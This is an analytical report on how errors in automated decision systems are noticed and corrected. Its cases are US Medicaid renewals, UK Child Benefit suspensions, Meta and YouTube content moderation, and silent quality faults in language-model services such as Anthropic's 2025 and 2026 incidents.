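A state must first try to renew coverage automatically, using data it already holds, and it sends a form only to people whose eligibility it cannot confirm that way. In most states the income limit for adults is at or below 133% of the federal poverty level, while the median limit for children is 255%. Suppose a mother and daughter have a family income of 180% of that level, and the state's wage data are enough to renew the daughter but not the mother. A system that treats the household as one unit sends a form that covers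 both and removes both if nobody returns it. The state's records would show that it sent the form and received no reply by the deadline, which is an ordinary reason to end coverage.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, wrote to all states about this on 30 August 2023. CMS's *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023) identifies children as the group most commonly affected and incorrect programming as one of the causes. In a public notice the same day, CMS (2023) said only that "a number" of states were affected. By late August states had removed more than 5.5 million people, 74% of them for procedural reasons such as a missing form, according to Disability Scoop's *Feds Warn Medicaid Programs Against Wrongly Dropping Beneficiaries*. Those procedural removals total about 4.1 million people, including an unspecified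 number removed because of the household errors.

CMS gave the states two weeks to report and told them to stop the wrongful removals immediately. A state that could not quickly identify the family members it had wrongly removed had to restore coverage for the whole household. A state that could not identify the affected households, and chose to suspend renewals while it fixed its system, had to suspend all renewals. CMS thus accepted that some ineligible people would temporarily keep their coverage so that eligible people would not lose theirs.

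NAMD, the association of state Medicaid directors, replied that the issue had "not emerged previously" and that CMS had identified it about two weeks earlier. CMS described the rule itself as longstanding. Both may be right. The fault could do little harm during the pandemic because states were not removing people from Medicaid, much as Knight's old code did nothing until an order reached it. But states also renewed coverage before the pandemic, so earlier errors may have gone unnoticed.

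Several states' systems had the same fault, perhaps partly because they shared suppliers. At least 25 states have hired the consulting firm Deloitte to build or run such systems. But separate teams could also have misread the rule in the same way, like the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

### Michigan's disputed Medicaid denials

Deloitte runs Michigan's system too. NPR's *'I just wanted to give up'* (July 2026), based on an investigation by KFF Health News, reported that the system had wrongly denied coverage to people with disabilities or put them in programmes with fewer benefits. Marie Noon qualified through a programme for disabled people who work. The system did not register her disability, so it compared her pay with a lower limit and rejected her. She paid hundreds of dollars for medicines before a lawyer got the denial overturned.

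Deloitte said it had found "no system anomalies causing routine denials" for disabled people, and that people lose benefits for many reasons. Michigan's health department said it was not aware of any widespread or systemic problem with disability cases. KFF Health News had documents, e-mails and accounts from lawyers and patients, but no count of wrongful denials, so its reports are better evidence that individual errors occurred than of how common they are. An audit of denied applicants whose files contain evidence of a disability could largely settle how common the errors are. Until someone does one, there is no date of recognition to record. The result would matter beyond Michigan because states are now changing these systems to meet new federal requirements, such as checks on employment.

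### Child benefit and travel records in the UK

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, who must normally live in the UK. In 2025 it used border data from the Home Office, the UK interior ministry, to look for parents who had moved abroad. The data came mainly from details that airlines collect before departure, so they included people who had cancelled a trip. They also missed the return journeys of people who flew out and came home by ferry, by train or across the Irish land border.

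HMRC knew it could not rely on travel data alone. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first searched payroll records for signs that the parent still worked in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC then suspended 3,656 payments and found 61% of those claimants ineligible. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) found that HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process for the full launch in August 2025, because experienced staff were not available and temporary staff would have found the check too hard. Operational staff, analysts and policy staff made this decision at a workshop without formally assessing the risk.

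The Home Office also searched five years of travel instead of one, so the data could flag a parent for an absence before the child was born. HMRC detected the change only after the launch, because the data flagged about the same share of claimants as in the pilot.

HMRC began with 200 to 400 new cases a week and had opened about 2,000 by mid-September. It then increased the rate to more than 1,400 a week and eventually to 5,240. Starting small did not help, because HMRC multiplied the weekly volume before it knew the outcome of any case. Claimants had a month to reply, and HMRC only began to decide cases in October.

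Claimants' calls might have given an earlier warning. They came to 10% of open cases in the week of 11 August, fell to 4% in mid-September, and stayed at 12% or more from early October. HMRC had expected more calls as the volume rose and had not set a normal level for them. Complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not increase, presumably because a few thousand unhappy families are a small share of 6.9 million.

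By mid-October, claimants, members of parliament and the press were reporting wrongful suspensions. *Child Benefit* (Tomlinson, 2026), a written answer from a Treasury minister, also dates HMRC's awareness to mid-October, about ten weeks after the problem began. HMRC stopped opening cases at the end of the month, but in the two weeks from 20 October it still suspended about 5,600 payments, nearly a quarter of the 23,794 total. If these cases resembled the rest, about 3,400 of the families were eligible.

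### Counting the wrong suspensions

In September 2026 HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told parliament that 14,400 of the suspended claimants were eligible and 9,300, or 39%, were not. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives a much lower number of eligible claimants, over 8,000. The difference is probably the 5,327 people whose payments HMRC restored automatically after it ran a simpler payroll check in the autumn.

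The share of closed cases found ineligible rose from 8% in November 2025 to 41% by February 2026, because eligible parents had good reason to reply quickly and HMRC closed their cases first. The same effect could distort the results of the second launch, which began in March 2026 with the payroll check restored and a month's notice before any suspension. Almost half of the first 650 closed cases were ineligible, but about 3,400 were still open in late July.

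Each group in the 39% split may include people who belong in the other. HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so it may have accepted some who lived abroad. It also ended payments to people who never answered, some of whom may have been eligible.

Northern Ireland had a much worse rate. HMRC opened 826 cases there, and 744 of the claimants, or 90%, were eligible. An HMRC director told MPs that the pilot had probably looked at only about 140 cases there, and that this may have been too few to reveal the problem (PublicTechnology, *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle*, 2026). This explanation is weak. In the pilot as a whole, 46% of matches were eligible or dropped out at the payroll check, so a typical group of 140 would have had about 64 such cases, give or take 12, while a group with a 90% rate would have had 126. The payroll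 check may have narrowed the gap in the pilot, but a separate count for Northern Ireland would probably still have shown it.

HMRC admitted making errors, apologised, and backdated the payments. It also cited about £60 million in savings and the low number of complaints, and said that staff rather than software had decided each suspension. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

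### Errors nobody knew about and errors nobody would accept

| Case | Onset | First available signal | Recognition | Halt | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | October 2013 | Probably within months, from the first protests | By August 2015 | August 2015 | Refunds by 2017, settlement in January 2024 |
| Robodebt | 2015 | Legal advice in 2014 | September 2019 | November 2019 | From 2020 |
| Medicaid by household | Spring 2023, perhaps years earlier | Probably the first removals of eligible children | Mid-August 2023 | From 30 August 2023, state by state | Coverage restored to the date of removal |
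| Michigan Medicaid denials | Unknown | 2025 or earlier | None | None | Case by case, on appeal |
| UK Child Benefit | August 2025 | Payroll check in the 2024 pilot | Mid-October 2025 | End of October 2025 | Mostly by December 2025 |

The delay in the Medicaid household case seems to have been mostly due to ignorance, since CMS acted about two weeks after it identified the fault. HMRC knew in advance that its data was weak, but the people in charge did not learn until October what removing the payroll check was doing to families, and then they accepted it quickly. They would have known in August if they had counted each week how many suspended claimants had a current UK job.

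In Robodebt, by contrast, the legal objection was on file before the first debt, so some part of the government knew about the main problem throughout the scheme's four years. Another chart of error rates might not have shortened that time much, because officials were defending averaging itself as a way to calculate debts, and every debt was consistent with that method. MiDAS falls somewhere between the two cases. Its managers had thousands of appeals and a growing fund, but it is unclear when any of them concluded that the findings were wrong.

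Accepting the error also cost the agencies very different amounts. HMRC had to restart payments it would have made without the error, while the Australian government had to repay more than $750 million it had already counted as savings. That may have made Australian officials slower to accept that the money wasn't theirs.

HMRC could also check its suspicions against payroll records it already held. The Australian department left that checking to claimants, and treated those who could not produce old payslips as debtors. Michigan's agency and the state Medicaid systems also proceeded when people did not reply. An agency that does this will record many of its errors as confirmed cases, because its files do not distinguish a person who never saw the letter from one who had no answer to it.

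## Content moderation: one mistaken decision copied across a platform

Facebook removed 23.8 million posts, comments and other items in the European Union in the first half of 2025, or about 130,000 a day. Software made four in five of these removals, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Staff can't judge that many items one by one, so platforms use software to apply earlier human decisions to new posts. A matching list applies a decision to every copy of the same item. A classifier is a model trained on many earlier decisions, and it applies what it has learned to similar posts.

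### Matching lists

A matching list holds fingerprints, or hashes, of banned pictures, videos or texts. Each hash is a short string of data that software calculates from the item. One method shrinks a picture to eight rows of nine grey squares and records whether each square is brighter than the one to its right, which gives 64 yes-or-no answers. A resized or slightly blurred copy gives almost the same answers, so the software can recognise it by allowing a few differences.

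The software compares each upload with the list and deletes any match or adds a warning screen. Reviewers can also list harmless items that the software should leave alone. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calls its lists Media Matching Service banks. It can run them over old posts as well as new uploads, so one wrong entry can remove pictures posted years earlier.

The fingerprint covers only the picture, so a journalist who posts a banned image to report on it and a gang member who posts it to recruit get the same result unless another check covers the caption. If the entry is wrong, every removal it causes is wrong, but copies of one picture are too small a share of all decisions to change the platform's overall error rate much.

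Companies also share fingerprints of terrorist material through an industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, so a wrong entry could remove a picture from several platforms at once. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, said in a comment to Meta's Oversight Board that it was unclear whether Meta's own lists included the shared fingerprints, though it thought the list in the case described below was probably internal (CDT, 2022).

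### Removal thresholds

A classifier gives each post a score for how likely it is to break a rule, and the platform removes posts that score above a threshold. Suppose that on one platform 2 million posts a day score 0.95 or more, and 95% of them really break the rules. Another million score between 0.90 and 0.95, and 70% of those break the rules. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 has these effects:

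| | Threshold 0.95 | Threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed per day | 2,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Correct removals | 1,900,000 | 2,600,000 |
| Wrong removals | 100,000 | 400,000 |

Removals rise by half, but wrong removals quadruple because the classifier has lower confidence in the added posts. The platform also removes 700,000 more posts that break the rules, so the change could still be worth making.

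Updating the classifier can have the same effect as changing the threshold. If a new version scores every post 0.05 higher, the platform removes the same extra million posts even though the threshold is still 0.95. The wrongly removed posts may have nothing visible in common, unlike copies of a wrongly listed picture, so complaints about them are harder to group.

Meta first runs a new matching tool or classifier in a mode that only logs what it would have done, and people check a sample of the results. After launch, the company monitors the number of removals, appeals and successful appeals. If a list entry looks abnormal, reviewers judge it again. If a classifier looks abnormal, reviewers label a sample of its recent decisions or the company withdraws it.

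### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests in Colombia over a police killing, a Facebook user posted a comment with a cartoon version of the national police crest that showed three officers beating a person on the ground. In January 2022, Meta's software removed the comment, which had been viewed three times, because the cartoon matched an entry on a list for criminal organisations.

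The user appealed, and Meta kept the cartoon down but gave a different reason, its rule against inciting violence. The user then appealed to the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. Once the Board chose the case, Meta found that the cartoon broke neither rule and restored it, about a month after removing it. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) reports that a human reviewer had put the image on the list by mistake.

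Other users who posted the same cartoon had it removed in the same way. They appealed 215 of the removals, and 210 of the appeals (98%) succeeded. Meta's reviewers had therefore judged the picture harmless 210 times while it was still on the list of banned images.

Each successful appeal restored one copy and left the entry in place, much as Australian tribunals cancelled one Robodebt claim at a time. The number of removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to a Meta engineering team around the time Meta removed the user's comment, but a month later nobody had reviewed the entry. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the staff who could judge the picture. Meta said that some delay was normal and did not say when it would have acted.

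Meta also told the Board that two reviewers must agree before a picture goes on a list of this kind. The Board's decision does not establish whether the second reviewer made the same mistake as the first or the safeguard did not work in this case.

The number of removals is not public because Meta barred the Board from publishing it, arguing that it would not accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems. On Facebook in the EU in 2025, complaints amounted to about 9% of removals. At that rate, 215 appeals would imply about 2,300 removals. The real number could be much larger, since people may not notice when their old comments disappear, and the Board called the number significant even for a company of Meta's size.

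The Board recommended that frequent successful appeals trigger a review of the entry, and that Meta set time limits for removing wrong entries and publish error rates for its lists. Meta accepted the first two recommendations in part in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*. Some teams already looked for entries with many appeals within 48 hours, and Meta expected more to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses an entry after a small number of successful appeals.

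Such a circuit breaker could act early. If 35% of removal complaints normally succeed, as on Facebook in the EU in 2025, the first ten appeals would all succeed by chance for only about one in 36,000 ordinary entries. Ten successes in a row would have been strong evidence that the cartoon's entry was a mistake, and reviewers granted 210 appeals against it.

Meta refused to publish error rates for its lists, saying the figures could mislead because another part of the system might correct a list's mistake. This objection has some merit for lists that only send pictures to reviewers, but it is weaker for the cartoon, which the list removed and no later step restored on its own.

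### A fault that removed nothing

Facebook also ranks some posts lower in people's feeds instead of removing them, including posts that fact-checkers have rated false. In October 2021 its engineers saw a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. Posts from accounts that repeatedly shared misinformation, which the system should have ranked lower, were getting up to 30% more views. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) described the fault from a leaked internal report.

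The engineers could not find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks, then came back several times until they fixed the ranking on 11 March 2022, about five months after they first noticed the surge. They also found that the system had failed to push down probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The defect had been in the code since 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021, so it lay dormant, like Knight Capital's old order function.

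The internal report described a "massive ranking failure" that put up to half of News Feed views at potential risk. Meta's spokesman said the company had seen five episodes with small, temporary rises in its metrics, and told TechHQ (2022) that The Verge had "vastly overstated" the problem. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a 30% rise in views for a small group of accounts can hardly change a platform-wide total, and a view exposed to a risk may not have contained a bad post.

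The error was detected fairly quickly but took a long time to stop, the reverse of the cases in which an agency needed years to accept that it was wrong. Engineers had to find the surge in their own data because users had no way to report it. An appeal requires someone who knows about a decision and was harmed by it. People who posted misinformation gained readers, and those readers could not tell that a post should have appeared lower in the feed.

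If the system had demoted too many posts instead, the people who posted them could have complained. In the first half of 2025, Facebook demoted 9 million items in the EU because of fact-checks, received 208,000 complaints and reversed 9,300 of the demotions. People can also challenge a decision to leave a post up, but only if they saw the post and reported it.

Appeal counts can also hide failures to remove posts. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), a bug lowered the number of organised-hate posts that Facebook acted on. This could only have reduced appeals, which a manager might take as a sign of fewer mistakes.

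### YouTube in 2020

When the pandemic sent YouTube's reviewers home in spring 2020, the company let software remove more content on its own rather than limit removals to what the remaining reviewers could check. It published the results for the second quarter.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | Roughly half as many | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
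| Videos reinstated on appeal | About 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

The appeal counts come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*. Appeals stayed at about 3% of removals in both quarters, so that ratio did not reveal a change, but the share of appeals that succeeded doubled. As in the invented platform's table, mistakes grew faster than removals.

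The 161,000 reinstated videos are 1.4% of all removals, so at least that share was wrong, and the true share could be far higher. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers clear millions of videos flagged by software in a normal quarter, but in this quarter many flagged videos had no reviewer. YouTube also mostly stopped giving strikes, its penalties against an account, for videos removed without human review, which probably gave some people less reason to appeal. However, it assigned extra staff to appeals, which may have raised the success rate a little.

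YouTube knew in advance that it would remove harmless videos, so the decision itself contained no error to detect. It argued that leaving harmful videos up was worse, especially those involving violent extremism or danger to children, where removals more than tripled. Authors can appeal a wrong removal, but viewers cannot undo having seen a dangerous video. According to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020), YouTube's product chief, Neal Mohan, said that 44% of the removed videos had no views. That is a good result if the videos were harmful, but it also means that only their authors could have vouched for the harmless ones. By September the company planned to bring back more human review.

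### Meta's move in the other direction

In January 2025 Meta decided it was removing too much content. It narrowed automated removal, which has much the same effect as raising a threshold, and argued that this would allow more speech and cause fewer mistakes. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reported Meta's claim that mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half in one quarter. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) later put the reduction at more than 75%.

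A platform that halves its removals will also halve its mistaken removals, even if its software is no more accurate. Facebook's spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million in the same quarter, so fewer removals may explain much of the drop in mistakes. People whose posts stayed up still benefited, but the change had a drawback, as violent content and harassment on Facebook rose.

### Error and reversal rates from 0.1% to 75%

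In December 2025, Meta began publishing its precision, the share of removals that are correct. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), staff review a sample of removed posts again, sometimes with two people judging each post and a third settling disagreements. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives the latest figures, about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026.

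The EU's Digital Services Act, the law behind the Facebook report, also lets users appeal to bodies independent of the platform. Two of the figures below come from such bodies and are reported in the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) and Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026).

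| Error or reversal figure | What it is a share of | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1% | All posts on Facebook and Instagram, third quarter of 2025 | Meta |
| 4.1% | Automated actions on Facebook and Instagram in the EU, first half of 2025 | Meta |
| About 10% | Posts removed from Facebook and Instagram, third quarter of 2025 | Meta |
| 30% | 165 million decisions that users appealed to the platforms themselves, all platforms in the EU | European Commission |
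| 52% | Closed cases at independent bodies about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, first half of 2025 | European Commission |
| About 75% | Cases in which the Appeals Centre could see the content, October 2025 to September 2026 | Appeals Centre Europe |

The 0.1% and the 10% describe the same mistakes, first as a share of all posts and then as a share of removals. They differ a hundredfold because Meta removes less than 1% of posts. Further down the table, people with a strong case make up a growing share of the total, since someone who loses an internal appeal and then goes to an independent body probably has a good argument. None of the figures is false, but only the 10% is an estimate of how often a removal is wrong.

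The 4.1% rate is based on automated actions that Meta later reversed, and the company notes that some errors are not restored and that restored items were not always errors. The rate also varies widely by language. For Facebook posts and comments, it was 5.9% in Slovenian, 10.7% in English, 18.5% in German and 24.7% in Maltese. All 24 languages have rates above 4.1%, presumably because the combined figure includes other kinds of action that Meta rarely reverses.

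Reversal rates vary just as much by rule. When users appealed, Facebook restored 12% of the posts it had removed under its rule on hateful conduct, but 94% of those removed under its rule on cybersecurity. The 94% is close to the cartoon's 98%. A faulty entry on a list of dangerous links would produce such a figure, though Meta gives no explanation. Users appealed fewer than 3% of the cybersecurity removals, so the rest may well have been correct.

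Since July 2025 the platforms have had to report their figures on a common template, including recall, the share of rule-breaking content that the software catches. Recall would help reveal errors that draw no appeals. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first reports from eight platforms. Facebook reported a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%, so by its own estimate its software missed nearly half of the rule-breaking content. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, rounded to 100%, but that figure is of little use because software that removed nothing would also be right about almost every post.

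YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' videos and 99.96% for advertisements. Taken at face value, the first figure means the software catches about one rule-breaking video in 700. That is hard to reconcile with 2020, when software first detected 95% of the videos YouTube removed, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), so the company probably calculated something else. Trujillo and colleagues also found that three platforms broke the figures down by country when the template asked for languages, and that Pinterest gave no breakdown. For now, these numbers are not a safe basis for comparing platforms. The Commission discussed the reports with the platforms at a workshop on 2 December 2026.

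### Suspended accounts

A wrong suspension does more harm than a wrong removal, since the user loses every post, contact and message. Facebook closed 108.7 million accounts in the EU in the first half of 2025, 97% of them automatically. Most were probably fake, but users complained about 3.8 million closures, and Facebook restored 861,537 accounts, or about 4,800 a day. The restored accounts were only 0.8% of closures, so they would barely show on a chart of all closures.

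Germany's regulator received more than 2,000 complaints about platforms in 2025, most often about accounts or services restricted without adequate reasons, and opened 26 proceedings, according to InternetUA's *Ваш акаунт в Instagram можуть заблокувати без пояснень* (2026). The Appeals Centre's first report, covering November 2024 to August 2025, described people cut off from family and friends by unjust suspensions. More than three quarters of its decisions went against the platforms, but some of these were default decisions, made because the platform never sent the content, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*.

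The problem continued in 2026. In March, Camille Hanson, who teaches English online with her husband to nearly a million followers, learned that Meta was about to delete their accounts for fraud. A week later Meta rejected her appeal and allowed no further review. iFeng's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), which relays a New York Times investigation, also reports Meta's response that its older software had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. Meta said its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. By Meta's account, the five cases are therefore not evidence against the new tools, but Meta has not published the comparison behind the 13% figure.

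*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that software often decides the appeals as well. Like any second checker that relies on the same evidence, the software will tend to confirm the first mistake. *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026) reports that the Board raised "due process concerns" about Meta's account bans in June.

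Well-known users can raise the alarm without relying on the appeal form, which is all an ordinary user has. In autumn 2026 Meta restricted Brazilian president Lula's campaign, the US protest coalition No Kings and a Senate candidate in Florida, and blamed errors in its systems each time (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*).

### What the figures leave out

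Appeal counts leave out people who give up, never notice the decision, or can't find the form. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reported the European Commission's preliminary finding that Meta's process for challenging decisions fell short of the law. The Commission has since accepted Meta's commitments to make the process easier. If more people then appeal, the number of reversals could rise without any increase in mistakes.

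Sampling avoids this problem, but platforms publish the results as averages over months. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug had more than doubled wrong removals for a "very brief period" of late 2025. Meta's two figures for the previous quarter, quoted in Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, add up to more than 52.7 million wrong removals on Facebook and Instagram, or about 570,000 a day. If the bug doubled that rate for three days, it would have caused 1.7 million additional wrong removals but raised the quarter's total by only 3%. Without Meta's note, nobody outside the company could have detected the bug from the published figures.

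The platforms also don't publish how many mistakes share a cause. The 52.7 million mistakes could be mostly separate misjudgements, or a few thousand bad list entries and thresholds could account for half of them. The average precision would be the same in both cases, but in the second a platform could undo millions of mistakes by correcting a few thousand settings. Human reviewers would once have come across some of these patterns in their daily work. TikTok now has 41% fewer moderators for the EU than in October 2024, and in the first half of 2026 software made 94.1% of its 104 million removals there without human review, according to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026).

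## Language-model services: answers that get worse without an error message

A programmer who gets worse code from a language model than she would have got last week has nothing to compare it with, and the reply still arrives within seconds and looks like any other. Someone whose harmless post is deleted by a platform can at least see that the post is gone.

A language-model service sends each request to one of many servers that hold a copy of the model. The server produces the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and returns it with a code that means success. Companies usually monitor such a service like any other website, by counting failed requests, timing replies and checking that the servers respond. None of these measures depends on the content of the replies, so they can all look normal while the replies are wrong.

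Wrong content is also harder to recognise here than in the invented benefit agency, where each claimant had one correct payment. A request to a model can have many good answers, and most services choose tokens partly at random, so the same request may get a good reply one time and a poor one another. A user who gets a poor reply can't tell whether a fault, bad luck or an unclear request caused it.

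Pandey and Singh give two examples of silent faults in the software around a model, where the model itself worked correctly. In the first, two processes handled the same conversation at the same time. Each read the history, added a turn and saved it, so the process that saved last erased the other's turn. The model then answered from an incomplete history, and every request returned the success code. The researchers noticed only because they were testing how well models stay consistent over long conversations, and the scores fell when many sessions ran at once. In the second, a model called two tools in the same reply, and the software that streamed the reply in chunks merged the two calls into a single garbled instruction.

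### Incidents that people report

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares incidents that Microsoft recorded in services such as Azure OpenAI between June 2020 and February 2024 with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services. Engineers or customers reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents and 13.7% of the others. Automatic monitors detected the rest.

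The 38.3% does not measure how often these services fail silently. The researchers also classified a smaller set of severe incidents by hand, and only 14.5% of those involved invalid output, such as low-quality replies or a content filter that blocked harmless requests. The rest involved slow or unavailable services or failed deployments. If the two sets are comparable, invalid output explains at most 14.5 of the 38.3 percentage points, so people also reported many failures that an ordinary monitor could have caught. This may be partly because nearly half of the services were still in development or preview.

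The monitors also raised more false alarms, which made up 11.0% of the incidents they reported, compared with 3.8% for other services. Engineers can normally reduce missed incidents by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. These monitors did worse on both, so changing the alarm thresholds would probably not have been enough. Chen and colleagues found that many of the monitors had been adapted from ones built for other kinds of service.

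Incidents that people reported also took longer to resolve. Engineers passed 14.3% of them to a different team, against 9.3% of those that monitors detected, partly because an automatic alert usually names the failing service and a complaint about a strange reply does not. The researchers found that worn-out chips could produce gibberish, and that in another case the software ignored a deployment error and left an invalid model answering requests.

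These figures come from one company, Microsoft, which allowed the researchers to publish only normalised numbers. The data end in February 2024, and Microsoft has probably improved its monitors since then.

### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced three faults within three weeks. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), by Sam McAllister, explains them in unusual detail.

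The routing fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software started sending some ordinary requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers being prepared for requests of up to a million tokens. At first this affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August a routine change to how the company spread its traffic increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Follow-up messages in a conversation usually went to the same wrong server, so some users got a series of poor replies while others noticed nothing.

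About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Misrouting a small share of requests can affect this many users. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted at random, someone who sends 45 requests has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted.

The corruption fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. As a result, some English replies contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

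The third fault made the software drop the most likely token from consideration. Suppose the model is writing a program that should process every item in a list, and it gives "<=" a 98% probability and "<" 1.5%. If "<=" is missing, the software will probably write "<", and the program will run normally but skip the last item. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers had added a workaround for an occasional missing token. They removed it in a rewrite on 26 August because they believed they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had also been hiding a deeper defect in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. Whether the defect appeared depended on unrelated details, such as whether a debugging tool was on, so the same request could fail once and then work.

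### How Anthropic found the faults

Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It began to investigate in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent. By then developers were sharing examples on Reddit, X and YouTube, and some suspected that the company was deliberately throttling its models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand.

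Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, but the engineers did not immediately connect the two. They had no system for comparing complaints with recent server changes. They removed the corruption fault on 2 September and corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the routing fault began, but the correction did not reach every platform until 18 September. On 9 September, Anthropic's status-page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), still described only two faults. On 12 September the company added that the second had also affected Opus 3.

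Most of the exposure to the routing fault may have come in its last week. If Sonnet 4 received a million requests a day and the fault affected an average of 5% of them after the traffic change, it would have affected 192,000 requests in the first 24 days and 300,000 in the last six. The 5% is a guess, since Anthropic published only the starting share and the peak. If it is roughly right, recognising the fault by 28 August, even 23 days after the onset, would have prevented more than half of the exposure.

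Anthropic's own evaluations, in which it scores a model's answers on sets of tasks, did not show the decline. This was partly because the model often corrects its own isolated mistakes. For example, it may fix a wrong line of code before giving its final answer if it runs the program and the program fails.

An error that affects a small share of requests also has little effect on an average score. Suppose a model answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly, but only 60% when requests go to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are affected, the average score falls by 0.16 percentage points, while chance alone moves it by about 1.3 points between runs. If 16% are affected, the score falls by 3.2 points, which is large enough to raise suspicion. The test would show that drop only if its requests took the same route as customers' requests, and Anthropic was not running evaluations continuously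 on its live systems.

Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits its engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't see the replies that people were complaining about. Relaxing these rules for every complaint would weaken users' privacy. Anthropic instead promised tools for investigating the reports that users submit.

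The company also promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its live systems. It added a check for unexpected characters to its release process, which would catch a repeat of the corruption fault, and replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation that runs slightly slower. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) cites Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who criticized the company for apparently lacking unit tests for this code and relying on more evaluations instead. The criticism is fair for the missing token, because a small test could compare the shortcut's answer with the exact one without judging any text. However, the defect appeared only under certain conditions, so the test would have had to run under the same conditions as the live service.

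### Claude Code in spring 2026

Seven months later, users complained again, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product. The Claude API was unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude Code's model does before answering, because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results on most tasks but much faster replies. Users said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company restored the old default and called the change "the wrong tradeoff". The software had worked as Anthropic intended for those 34 days, so the delay resembles those in the benefit cases, where agencies disputed whether there was an error at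 all, though Anthropic conceded far sooner.

A bug appeared in Claude Code on 26 March. The program normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so that the model can refer to its reasons for previous steps. To save money, it was supposed to delete the old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. The bug made it do so again at every later step, and the model became forgetful and repetitive.

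Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff did not catch the bug. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff who tried to reproduce it. Anthropic needed over a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

The same bug probably made users reach their usage limits sooner, because the servers had to reprocess text that they would otherwise have cached. This side effect could be measured without reading anyone's conversation. A chart of how often resumed sessions missed the cache might have shown a jump on 26 March, although Anthropic doesn't mention whether it had such a chart.

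On 16 April, the company told the model to keep its messages short and limit most final answers to about 100 words. Weeks of testing had shown no decline. Engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing the instructions line by line, and found that this one had lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. They withdrew it on 20 April.

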